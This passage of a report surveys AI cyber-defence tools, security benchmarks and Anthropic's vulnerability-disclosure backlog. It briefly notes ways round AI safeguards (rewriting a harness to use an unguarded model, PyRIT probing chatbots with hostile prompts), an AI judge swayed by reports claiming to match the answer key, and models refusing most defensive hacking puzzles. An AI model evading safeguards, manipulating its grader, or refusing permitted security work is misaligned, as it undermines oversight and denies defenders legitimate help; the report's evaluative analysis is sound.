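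The operator then signs the shield with a cryptographic key and publishes it to a registry, a server from which the protected machines download it. Each machine checks the signature before loading anything. In *Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026), once the machine has started, the kernel accepts eBPF programs only through signed loaders, so an intruder with administrator rights shouldn't be able to add their own. A signature proves who approved the shield and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the shield works.

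Each machine also uses its TPM, a chip that makes records hard to falsify, to record every shield it loads or removes. If the record doesn't match Shirudo's expected record, the machine loads no more shields and counts as compromised. The operator can check these records later to confirm which machines had protection.

Shirudo's shields are meant to be temporary. The operator keeps an ordered list of shields to add and delete, and each machine applies any entries that are new to it. When the patch arrives, the operator adds a deletion to the list, because an old shield could interfere with new software or lead a busy team to delay installing the patch. Bisi, an independent engineer, stresses that Shirudo doesn't replace patching.

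### What the tests of Shirudo found

OpenAI reports that in one controlled test, its coding agent, Codex, wrote a shield against a Java flaw known as Java4Shell, and the shield stopped an attack on a running copy of Elasticsearch, a widely used search service. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026) adds that the team attached the shield before trying the exploit and the service stayed online. The test shows that the method can work, but it involved one flaw and one service, and the team already knew which attack was coming.

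A larger experiment by Fastabend and colleagues shows the limits more clearly. They had a language model write detectors, which identify attacks but don't stop them, for 489 serious flaws that they could reproduce.

| Result | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Detector loaded and passed its tests | 317 |
| A required kernel module was missing | 89 |
| The kernel's safety check rejected the detector | 34 |
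| The place to attach the detector was missing | 22 |
| The agent could not identify the relevant source code | 20 |
| The kernel refused to attach the detector | 7 |

About 65% of the detectors worked, or 79% excluding those that failed because of missing modules. Those failures may have been due more to the test machine than to the method.

Blocking attacks is much harder. By October the team had only 30 verified shields that did so, and didn't know how many of the 317 detectors it could convert. A program may detect an attack at one point in the kernel but be able to stop it only at another, where blocking also affects legitimate software. For example, a detector can spot the CopyFail attack deep inside the kernel, but the available block prevents programs from creating sockets, the endpoints they use to communicate. Someone has to decide whether that protection is worth the disruption,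 and the answer will differ between a public web server and a hospital's patient records.

Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*, reports that Shirudo isn't ready for production. Its developers haven't finished the signing system, which covers loading a shield but not yet the steps that attach it to the kernel and later remove it. Shirudo also depends on recent additions to Linux, so the old machines that go longest without patches may be unable to run it. Java programs can use another type of shield, but they load it when they start, so some shields may still require a restart. Bisi had tried Shirudo only in an online lab when he wrote about it, and LeMagIT's *Shirudo* (2026) also concludes that it hasn't been tested in real conditions.

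### Searching other people's code and protecting one's own

Anyone can run Anthropic's harness on code they can read, including much of the software the internet depends on. A criminal would get a reliable crash and an analysis of how to exploit it, but not a finished exploit. Claude's safeguards might stop them there, unless they rewrote the harness to use an open-weight model. Attackers have already adopted CyberStrikeAI, an openly published security testing tool.

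Even so, publishing this harness probably added little risk. Hadrian's OpenHack and the RAPTOR harness are also free, and Cloudflare built its own with a similar sequence of search, attempted disproof and independent checking. A competent criminal group could also build one. Publication probably most helps people who couldn't have built a harness themselves, including inexperienced attackers as well as overworked maintainers.

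Shirudo is much less useful to an attacker because, like a patch, it protects only the machine it runs on. It also restricts who can load eBPF programs, which malware has used to hide inside Linux.

This work could also help attackers, though. An agent has to reproduce an exploit before it can test a shield, so that part of the work is as dual-use as Anthropic's harness. Fastabend and colleagues say they often package a shield with the files that reproduce the flaw, for testing. An operator who shared such a package publicly could give attackers a working demonstration before most users had a patch. Even without those files, attackers could tell from the shield roughly where the flaw is. A stolen signing key would be worse, because its holder might be able to load programs into the kernel of every machine that trusts the key. Operators therefore need to protect the key at least as carefully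 as any administrator's password.

### Codex Security and the Defense Factory

OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lets programmers do security work in Codex, where they already write code. Companies can also build a command-line version into automated processes. OpenAI includes it in the Defense Factory, a published design for continuously finding and fixing flaws across an organisation. The design also uses skills for scanning code, sorting findings and repairing flaws.

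The Defense Factory starts with an inventory of the organisation's systems. Agents search those systems for flaws and reproduce what they find in a realistic test environment. They then identify the team that owns the affected system, prepare a patch, and test again after the team installs it. The agents pass what they learn from one step to the next in a shared file called SECURITY.md, so a later scan can concentrate on changes and unresolved risks.

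The main steps the design adds beyond what Anthropic's harness does are finding the owner and testing the installed patch. Both address common delays in large companies, where a report can sit for weeks because nobody knows who should fix the problem. They also make the design less useful to attackers, who don't have a victim's staff list or permission to update its servers.

OpenAI puts each agent in an environment that lasts only for one run, supplies credentials through a controlled intermediary, and monitors what the agent does. It advises companies to start with small batches that people review. Companies can then give agents more work without giving them permission to change more systems. OpenAI learned some of this during an internal security sprint with more than 250 staff, when it stopped sending findings to teams until its agents got better at removing duplicates.

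A design is safer to release than a working system, but readers have to build the system themselves. Cloudflare or a large bank could do so, while a company with two IT staff would struggle even to complete the inventory.

### Releases by Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google, Meta and Microsoft have published code for different jobs. Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen, from 2024, uses a language model to write the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests. Writing these by hand takes skill and time, so many parts of important projects lack them. Like Anthropic's harness, the tool can help both attackers and defenders, although fuzzing was already common among attackers. It works with models from more than one company.

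Meta's LlamaFirewall (2025) protects AI agents by checking incoming text for attempts to hijack them and scanning the code they write for insecure patterns. Like Shirudo, it mainly helps whoever installs it. Microsoft's PyRIT (2024) sends hostile prompts to AI systems to see which prompts get past their safeguards. A company can use it to test its own chatbot, and an outsider can use it to probe the same chatbot.

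Developers may also stop maintaining the tools they publish. Microsoft released OneFuzz, a system for running fuzzers on a large scale, in 2020 and archived it in 2023. Organisations that had built their testing around it had to maintain the code themselves or switch to another tool. Anthropic's users, by contrast, know from the start that they will have to maintain the code themselves.

### Licences, defaults and commercial motives

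A licence determines whether companies can safely build on published code. GitHub lists the licence of Anthropic's harness as "other", which usually means the site didn't recognise it as a standard licence, so a company would need to read the terms before putting the code into a product. Meta releases much of its security code under the permissive MIT licence but applies its own terms to some of the models that go with it. The choice of licence for Shirudo is partly technical, because the Linux kernel rejects eBPF programs that enforce security rules unless they declare a licence compatible with its own. Terms that forbid misuse mostly create paperwork for honest users, because criminals will ignore them.

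Default targets influence ordinary users more than they do determined attackers. Anthropic starts newcomers on a small program with deliberate flaws, then an open-source library with known ones, so they can learn without endangering anyone. Requiring proof that the user owns the code would work only in a service that the developer runs itself, because anyone could delete the check from a public copy of the harness.

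The strongest control on the harness is the model it uses. Anthropic built it to run on Claude, through its own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Claude's safeguards apply unless someone rewrites the code. Users also pay for Claude whenever they run the harness, and the project page promotes Claude Security near the top. Shirudo has commercial connections too. Cisco based it on Tetragon, which is also the foundation of Live Protect, a feature of Cisco's paid products, and the demonstration was good publicity for Codex. But a finished shield doesn't need an AI model to run, so an operator could stop paying OpenAI and keep using it, or have a different model write the next one.

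Anthropic can fairly argue that tying the harness to Claude is safer than supporting every model. This is a weaker reason to exclude other companies' hosted models, many of which also have safeguards and monitoring. Supporting those models would keep much of the safety benefit and give defenders an alternative if Anthropic refused their requests or raised its prices.

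## Designing and publishing a defensive benchmark

A team that installs one of these tools still has to choose a model to run in it. A defensive benchmark can help the team choose, and it lets outsiders check a developer's claims about its own product. How useful a score is depends largely on decisions the benchmark's designers make before anyone runs a model on it.

EVMbench is a good example because OpenAI and Paradigm published enough of it for others to rerun the tests and find mistakes.

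### Choosing the work to test

EVMbench tests models in three modes. In detect mode, a model reads a project's smart contracts and lists the flaws it finds. In patch mode, it changes the code to remove them. In exploit mode, it attacks contracts on a private practice blockchain and tries to take their money. The original version had 120 flaws from 40 security audits, most of which were open contests among independent auditors. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the size of each mode and the best score in February 2026.

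| Mode | Flaws | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

GPT-5, which was six months older than GPT-5.3-Codex, had scored 31.9% in exploit mode, according to OpenAI.

Cantina concludes that models are better at exploiting flaws than at finding or fixing them. Part of the difference may come from how the flaws were selected, since exploit mode covers only a selected fifth of those in detect mode. OpenAI suggests that attacking agents also do better because they have a clear goal and keep going until the money is gone. In detect mode, agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw.

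The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that telling agents where to look raised their success rate from 63% to 96% at exploiting vulnerabilities and from 39% to 94% at patching them. As in Forescout's tests, much of the difficulty was in finding the flaw, so a benchmark that gives the model a bug report or a line number is much easier than the work most defenders do.

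Defenders also have to watch for intruders and clean up after them. Meta's CyberSOCEval tests whether models understand malware analyses and reports about attackers. Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench has an agent investigate an attack by searching alerts and security logs. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither benchmark gives the model the disk of a compromised machine.

A benchmark from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tests whether AI agents can investigate a compromised cloud machine and plan its clean-up. The researchers attacked ten machines over a network, choosing attacks that resembled those on 372 real compromised machines, and saved a copy of each disk. The agent receives the disk and the alerts from a security product, then has to reconstruct the attack and write a clean-up plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 23 models,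 with 72.4%, but no model found and dealt with everything on any of the ten machines. Models were good at following up alerts, worse at finding the changes that let an intruder come back later, and worst at planning a complete clean-up.

A real incident involves several teams whose work overlaps. In *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) propose SOC-bench, a benchmark that would reflect this overlap. Agents would respond to a ransomware attack modelled on the one against Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, in five linked tasks that run from early detection to containment. They would get no hints about how the tasks connect, and some alerts would be late or false. SOC-bench is still a conceptual design, so it has no scores to compare with SecRespond's.

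Even benchmarks that test only repair often cover a narrow range of flaws. Several use only memory flaws in C and C++, which are also the default target of Anthropic's harness. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) compared seven repair benchmarks with *CWE-bench*, which they built at the company Collinear AI. The ones limited to memory flaws covered just one of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications. CWE-bench covers all ten, with 185 types of flaw in eight programming languages. The leading model varied by class of flaw, so a team that protects websites could easily choose the wrong model if it relied on a benchmark of memory flaws.

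| Benchmark | Maker | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | OpenAI and Paradigm | Smart contracts | A list of flaws, a patch or an attack |
| AutoPatchBench | Meta | Vulnerable code | A patch |
| CyberSOCEval | Meta | Malware analyses and threat reports | Answers about them |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Microsoft | Alerts and security logs | Answers about an attack |
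| SecRespond | Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | The disk of a compromised machine, with alerts | Reports and a clean-up plan |
| CWE-bench | Collinear AI | A project's code and a description of its threats | A patch |

### Finding tasks that models have not seen

Old public flaws are the easiest source of tasks, since somebody has already confirmed them and usually written a fix. But developers train models on text and code from the web, which may include a flaw's audit report, its fix and articles about both. A model can then recognise the code and recall the answer. Cutting off internet access during the test doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the answer in training.

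EVMbench is exposed to this problem. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) found that about 36 of the benchmark's 40 audits predated August 2025. GPT-5.2's training data ran to that month and Claude Opus 4.6's to May 2025, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditing company. Some of EVMbench's files contain a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find the files and leave them out of training. The string can't remove an audit report from a model that has already learned it, and it doesn't mark other copies of the report on the web.

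One way to check for leaks is to test a model without the information it would need to work out the answers. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports such a test on BOTS v1, a public practice investigation that the software company Splunk published in 2017. Some of the models tested without tools for searching the logs could still produce a substantial share of the answers. High scores on that dataset may therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

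A test can also use events that happened after the models came out. In March 2026, Peng and colleagues reran EVMbench with 26 combinations of model, harness and settings, then tried some of those combinations on 22 new thefts from smart contracts. In June 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues published *CyberChainBench*, a larger benchmark based on 541 real thefts. The table gives the best score in each test.

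| Test | Detect | Patch | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, original results | 45.6% | 41.5% | 72.2% |
| EVMbench, rerun by Peng and colleagues | 47.5% | Not tested | 61.1% |
| 22 new thefts, Peng and colleagues | 65.0% | Not tested | 0% |
| CyberChainBench | 37.5% | 23.4% | 43.7% |

Detection was better on the new thefts than on EVMbench, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the detect scores. The comparison is rough, because each theft involved a single flaw and some may have been easier to spot. But none of the five agents made a profit in any of the 110 exploit attempts, even with up to six hours for each theft. They often failed to understand how a contract depended on others, or gave up after several failed transactions.

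Models did find profitable attacks in Anthropic's December 2025 test, which also used thefts that happened after their training, so the zero result must depend partly on which thefts the researchers choose and how they set up the test. The models that got zero also date from February 2026 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. The result still shows that a high score on selected audit flaws was a poor guide to success against contracts in use.

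CyberChainBench takes its thefts from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reproduced attacks, so some of the models may have seen the answers. Its 43.7% therefore does not prove a quick recovery either. The results do suggest that repair remains difficult, since the best patch score was well below the best scores for detection and exploitation.

Benchmark makers can also plant new flaws in real software, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did. For each CWE-bench task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took an open-source project with a publicly known flaw and inserted new ones. They confirmed that the old public fix would not pass. This method gives makers new tasks with known answers, but the flaws they think of may differ from those that programmers introduce by accident.

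### Errors in the answer key

New tasks can still contain undetected errors, because few people have checked them. OpenZeppelin reviewed the EVMbench audits dated after August 2025, because models were least likely to have memorised those. It concluded that at least four flaws EVMbench classed as high severity could not be exploited.

In one of them, an attacker was supposed to cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. But the first cancellation erases the owner's address from the order, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without an owner. Another relied on a subtraction that went below zero and wrapped round to an enormous number. Old versions of the contract's programming language allowed this, but the version the contract uses stops the transaction instead.

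All four came from audits of Tempo, a payments blockchain. Paradigm had contributed these audits to the benchmark, and fewer outsiders had probably examined them than the contest findings. This part of EVMbench had the lowest risk of memorisation but also some of the least reliable answers.

OpenZeppelin says that four errors are enough to reorder a leaderboard. This seems right for the middle of the table but not for the top. Four flaws are about 3% of the 120 in the dataset. In the rerun of detect mode, 11 of the 26 combinations scored between 25% and 30%, while Claude Opus 4.6 led by 10 percentage points. More errors may remain, since OpenZeppelin reviewed only a small part of the dataset. The company sells audits and was working on its own AI security tools, so it had some interest in finding fault, but anyone can check its reasoning against the code.

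OpenAI and Paradigm do not appear to have replied publicly. OpenAI's page on EVMbench now gives a total of 117 flaws, with exploit scores of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5, but doesn't explain the revision. The total fell by three, but OpenZeppelin disputed four flaws, so it is unclear whether the audit led to the change. A short public list of corrections would have settled this. OpenZeppelin recommends a formal process for disputes, expert review before publication, and a working proof of concept for every flaw in the answer key.

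### Grading what a model finds

Grading an attack is fairly simple. EVMbench replays the agent's transactions on a fresh copy of the practice blockchain and checks whether the money moved. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* notes that this lets researchers repeat an attack exactly and confirm the outcome without relying on opinion.

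A written list of flaws is harder to grade, because two people can describe the same flaw in different words. EVMbench uses GPT-5 as a judge to compare the agent's report with each flaw in the answer key. Peng and colleagues tested the judge on altered versions of the real audit reports. It accepted all 120 that were still correct and wrongly accepted 3 of 120 that were not. It also accepted 4 of 120 wrong reports that began with a claim that the findings matched the answer key. Two newer models made only one mistake on each kind of wrong report. These results are reassuring, although an agent's report is likely to be messier than an edited audit.

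A more serious weakness is that detect mode measures only recall, the share of known flaws that the model finds. Suppose one model reports 60 flaws, 50 of which are in the answer key, and another reports 1,000, 60 of which are in the key. The second model has the higher recall, 50% compared with 42%, but a maintainer would much rather have the first. OpenAI can't easily tell whether an extra report is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human auditors missed. Experts could check a sample of the extra reports, which would be expensive, but defenders would learn much more from the benchmark.

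SecRespond grades whole reports and clean-up plans by splitting each case into small checks, 280 in all, and having three AI models judge every answer separately. Using three judges reduces the effect of one model's quirks but doesn't remove mistakes that all three share. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite research in which AI judges agreed with each other but not with the results of running the code. Nobody carries out SecRespond's clean-up plans, so a plan could pass the judges and still fail on a real machine.

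The harness and the size of the test also affect scores. Peng and colleagues ran three models in more than one harness, and the choice of harness changed detection scores by up to 5 percentage points. More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% in exploit mode on its lowest reasoning setting and 29.2% on its highest.

Exploit mode has only 24 flaws, so chance alone could account for a lead of a few points. If each flaw were an independent pass or fail, the 95% margin of error on a score would be roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score and n is the number of flaws. That is about 18 percentage points in either direction for a score of 72.2% on 24 flaws, and about 9 points for the best detect score, on 120 flaws. The 40-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

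### What counts as a successful repair

A patch has to stop the attack and leave the software working. The hypothetical image library, which doesn't check picture titles, shows why a benchmark must test for both.

| Patch | Stops the test attack | Software still works | Good repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | No | Yes | No |
| Reject every picture that has a title | Yes | No | No |
| Reject only the exact picture used in the test | Yes | Yes | No |
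| Check the length of every title | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the benchmark only reruns the attack, it will accept a patch that rejects every picture with a title, which would make the library useless to many people. An attacker doesn't have to keep the library usable, so a working exploit is enough to prove success.

CWE-bench calculates a patch's score as R = S × F, where S is 1 if the patch blocks the attacks and F is 1 if the software's normal functions still pass their tests. Each is otherwise 0, so a patch that meets only one condition scores 0. EVMbench uses the same principle in patch mode, as does CyberBench, a benchmark from Vals AI that covers crashes in open-source projects.

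The formula's scores are only as reliable as the tests behind them. The patch that rejects one particular picture would get full marks unless the benchmark also tried other pictures with long titles. Meta's AutoPatchBench tries to catch such patches by fuzzing the repaired program and comparing its behaviour with that of another version. A flaw may also appear in several places, as in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' example of a file server that lets users read files outside a shared folder. The defender has to repair every function with the same mistake, because an attacker needs only one.

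Tests can also be too strict. A programmer might fix the image library by cutting long titles short instead of rejecting them, and a test that expected an error message would fail this valid patch. CWE-bench used panels of AI agents to examine patches, and its developers reviewed by hand the cases in which the panel disagreed with the tests. They then added tests for incomplete repairs and rewrote those that required a particular solution. The final scores come entirely from running the code, not from the panels' judgments.

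Claude Opus 5.5 made a successful repair on its first attempt in 67% of the 250 tasks. Three other models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, scored within three percentage points of it, which is too close to pick a winner. With four attempts per task, Opus 5.5 solved 79% at least once.

The 79% figure is of limited use to a maintainer, because she has no answer key for checking which of the four patches is good. A model that solves the same tasks every time may be more useful to her than one that solves more tasks but only occasionally. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better by that measure, solving 138 tasks in all four attempts, compared with 132 for Opus 5.5.

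### Keeping some tasks private

Once a benchmark is public, its tasks begin to leak into training data. People copy the tasks into other projects, discuss the answers and post recordings of successful attempts, and these copies and posts rarely include the benchmark's canary string. A developer can therefore train on the answers, either accidentally or deliberately.

Collinear AI published 100 CWE-bench tasks and kept 150 private. Anyone can inspect the public tasks, with their tests and reference patches, and report errors. With the private ones, the company can measure models on flaws that nobody has explained online. At publication, the eleven models ranked similarly on both sets, and each model's two scores differed by an average of 2.7 points. If later models do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, that will be a sign of leakage.

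Other organisations are moving in the same direction. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, said in October that 60% of its general index now relied on private tasks or answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index for cyber defence. It combines 120 tasks from CWE-bench, a private test from the web company Vercel, with 131 tasks from CyberGym-E2E, a public benchmark from Berkeley in which models find, reproduce and repair memory flaws.

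If a benchmark's tasks are private, outsiders can't check the answer key. OpenZeppelin found the mistakes in EVMbench only because the benchmark was public. Testing a commercial model also means sending the private tasks to its developer's machines, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep the tasks or train on them. Publishing a sample and letting a few independent experts inspect the rest seems the best compromise, as long as the sample resembles the private tasks.

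Even a secret benchmark can become too easy to distinguish between models as they improve. According to Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". CyberGym, the benchmark on which CyberGym-E2E builds, is an example. By June 2026, LLM Stats listed CyberGym scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 68.7% for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1.

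Some of CyberGym's tasks may not need a language model. TrendAI, a security company, says that fuzzing and other traditional methods solved about 30% of the benchmark's tasks in under two minutes, at no AI cost. TrendAI is promoting its own system, which draws on the company's long record of past vulnerabilities. Benchmark makers would still do well to run ordinary security tools first and report the results, because otherwise a defender might pay for a model to do what a free fuzzer already does.

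### Exploit tasks as training material

Developers can use exploit tasks to train a model through reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt a task many times, grade each attempt automatically, and adjust the model to make successful behaviour more likely. EVMbench's exploit mode provides targets, a safe place to attack them and a program that checks whether an attack worked. Some companies already sell such material. BB Arena, which ranks models on attacks against websites, advertises similar practice targets for AI training on the same page as its leaderboard.

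A benchmark that checks whether a patch stops an attack has to include the attack, so removing exploit mode would not solve the problem. CWE-bench's public tasks contain attacks for this reason, and Collinear AI has also released 4,400 recorded attempts at the tasks. However, the company planted the flaws itself, so the attacks won't work on anyone's installed software. A model could still learn general techniques for both attack and repair from them.

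EVMbench probably adds little risk. The flaws it includes were old, and OpenAI describes them as publicly documented. Its 24 exploit tasks are also very few for training, and attackers can already study hundreds of real thefts in public collections. A larger concern may be the software that Paradigm published alongside the benchmark. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, users upload a contract's source code and choose an agent to examine it. This helps programmers check their contracts before launch, but the code of many contracts is public, so a thief could upload somebody else's.

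Exploit scores have informed important decisions. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. A test of finding and repairing flaws might not have revealed how dangerous the model was.

Public tests also let outsiders assess a model that few of them can use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview looked similar to GPT-5.5 in early comparisons, partly because both scored near the maximum on many benchmarks. Newer, harder tests of exploit-writing showed a large gap. Without those tests, the public would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's word that restricting access to the model was necessary.

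For this purpose, the public needs the scores and a clear account of the method, but not every attack. A developer could publish the detection and repair tasks and share the exploit tasks only with vetted evaluators, though fewer people could then find errors in the exploit tasks. For old flaws in smart contracts, open publication was probably the better choice, since secrecy would have protected very little. For recent browser flaws that many users have not yet patched, the exploit tasks should stay private. Artificial Analysis goes further and asks no model to build a working exploit for its defence index, although some tasks require a model to reproduce a crash.

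### Taking cost into account

Most benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds, but a defender with a fixed budget also needs to know what each success costs. Kassianik and colleagues compared models under spending limits on 39 hacking puzzles and on the 31 scored questions in the Splunk investigation.

A higher spending limit helped mainly with attack. On the hacking puzzles, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the success rate of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.4%. On the investigation, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 improved its score by less than one percentage point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on that task, 93.9%, with about 600 tool calls, while DeepSeek scored 73.0% with more than 4,400. Knowing which logs to search seems to have mattered more than searching many of them. The leak in this dataset makes the absolute scores doubtful,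 but it is less likely to explain why extra spending helped the same model so little.

Cost per success can be misleading by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solution on the hacking puzzles, $0.42, but solved only 9.4% of them. Its cost was low because it refused 106 of 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt on the puzzles. On the defensive investigation, Sol refused nothing and Fable's safeguards affected 5 of 93 attempts.

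This study and CWE-bench count refusals as failures, which is reasonable for a defender who has to use the model as sold. But the score is then a poor guide to what the same model could do with vetted access. Artificial Analysis shows blocked attempts separately in its defence index, which is more helpful because defenders can see whether applying for access might solve the problem.

The costs in these studies also leave out the cost of having people check the model's work. Suppose a team makes one attempt at each of many repairs. If c is the AI cost of an attempt, v is the cost of having a person review it, and p is the share of attempts that succeed, the average cost of a successful repair is (c + v) ÷ p. The table applies this formula to the CWE-bench results, using an invented review cost of $50 per patch and assuming that the reviewer always recognises a bad patch.

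| Model | Successful first attempts | AI cost per attempt | Cost per repair without review | Cost per repair with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | $1.85 | $2.76 | $77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | $3.70 | $5.69 | $83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | $3.87 | $6.03 | $84 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | $0.04 | $0.07 | $87 |

Without review, DeepSeek's repairs cost about one-fortieth as much as those of Opus 5.5, the next cheapest model in the table. Adding the cost of review makes DeepSeek the most expensive, because people spend more time reviewing patches that don't work. Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper than DeepSeek once a review costs more than about $11, which is less than seven minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Few people could check a security patch properly that quickly, so for most teams a model's accuracy will matter more than its price.

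## Getting reported vulnerabilities checked and fixed

Human review made up most of the cost of a repair in that example, and it also limits how quickly a model's discoveries make software safer. A flaw that a model has found remains just as dangerous until someone has confirmed it, told the maintainers, and written and released a patch, and users have installed the new version. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its partners in Project Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

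### Where findings wait

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with those from May. The May count of candidates comes from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). The other May figures come from a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

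| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms do most of the triage and write a report for the maintainers on each flaw they confirm. In early October, Anthropic said that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376, and 31,590 remained. Claude had added almost 9,000 candidates in about a month, while the firms had reviewed only a few hundred. At 1,000 reviews a month, roughly the average for the previous six months, the remaining candidates would take more than two and a half years to review.

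The firms confirmed 6,009 of the findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the rate doesn't show how many findings maintainers would want to receive. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, questions how this rate could rise while Anthropic was marking 1,668 more findings as duplicates. Both can be true under Anthropic's definition, but the rate is then a poor measure of how many new flaws there are. Anthropic explains that many of its reports turned out to describe the same flaws, and that it has stopped counting the extra reports.

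Confirmed flaws may then wait again to be reported. By November, the firms had passed only 1,862 findings to maintainers, and Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed reports of many others. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that other maintainers asked for a slower pace to give them time to respond. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, about 71% of all those sent.

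The longest delay is in patching. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May, but the number without a patch had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers produced a little over three patches a day in that period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, since some of the direct reports are false alarms and some real flaws aren't worth fixing.

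VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, about a third of the dashboard's total of 629. The ledger is probably incomplete, because VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic. But outsiders can't easily check the dashboard's total.

A finished patch then has to reach users in a release, and a project can shorten this step by releasing early. The data-transfer tool curl brought its next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, because of one serious flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The release also fixed 21 lesser flaws, but users still had to install it.

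### How OSS Scanner works

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October to bypass the review queue. Participating projects receive reports directly from the company's strongest models. The launch announcement, quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *OSS Scanner*, describes the reports as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". He argues that this solves a problem for Anthropic, but that whether it helps maintainers depends on how much time they have.

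A core maintainer applies by submitting a GitHub request. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the company uses criteria similar to those of Google's OSS-Fuzz, which favour established projects that are critical to infrastructure or user security. The company considers how exposed a project is to remote attack, how many users and other projects depend on it, and its age, activity and licence. Brand-new projects usually don't qualify, nor do most forks, which are separately developed copies of existing projects.

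Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The condition is sensible, but it excludes many of the projects that most need help. Those projects can still receive reviewed reports through the ordinary process.

Enrolled projects get an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed, and how often they run depends partly on how widely people use the project. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kinds of patches they want. They can also pause the reports or leave.

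An unreviewed finding doesn't start a mandatory disclosure deadline. Pogorelec explains that a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later validates the finding through its ordinary process and notifies the maintainers. This protects maintainers from racing against a deadline for a flaw that may not exist. Anthropic's shorter deadlines, which start in January 2027, don't cover unreviewed findings either. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to these findings. A finding validated after the change would presumably get the new deadline, but maintainers would benefit from knowing this before they enrol.

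### Results on serious and minor findings

Before the launch, penetration testers assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity that an early version of the scanner had made in 48 projects. Of these, 85 (87.6%) met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 (11.3%) were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one (1.0%) was invalid.

That is an impressive result, but the sample is small. Even if the testers had picked serious findings at random, one invalid result in 97 would be compatible with a true invalid rate of nearly 6%. The test also excluded minor findings, which were almost all that curl received when it enrolled. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email on 5 November that reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated 44 low and one medium.

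| Outcome | Test of serious findings | Reports to curl |
|---|---|---|
| Met the disclosure standard, or confirmed as a vulnerability | 85 (87.6%) | 5 (11.1%) |
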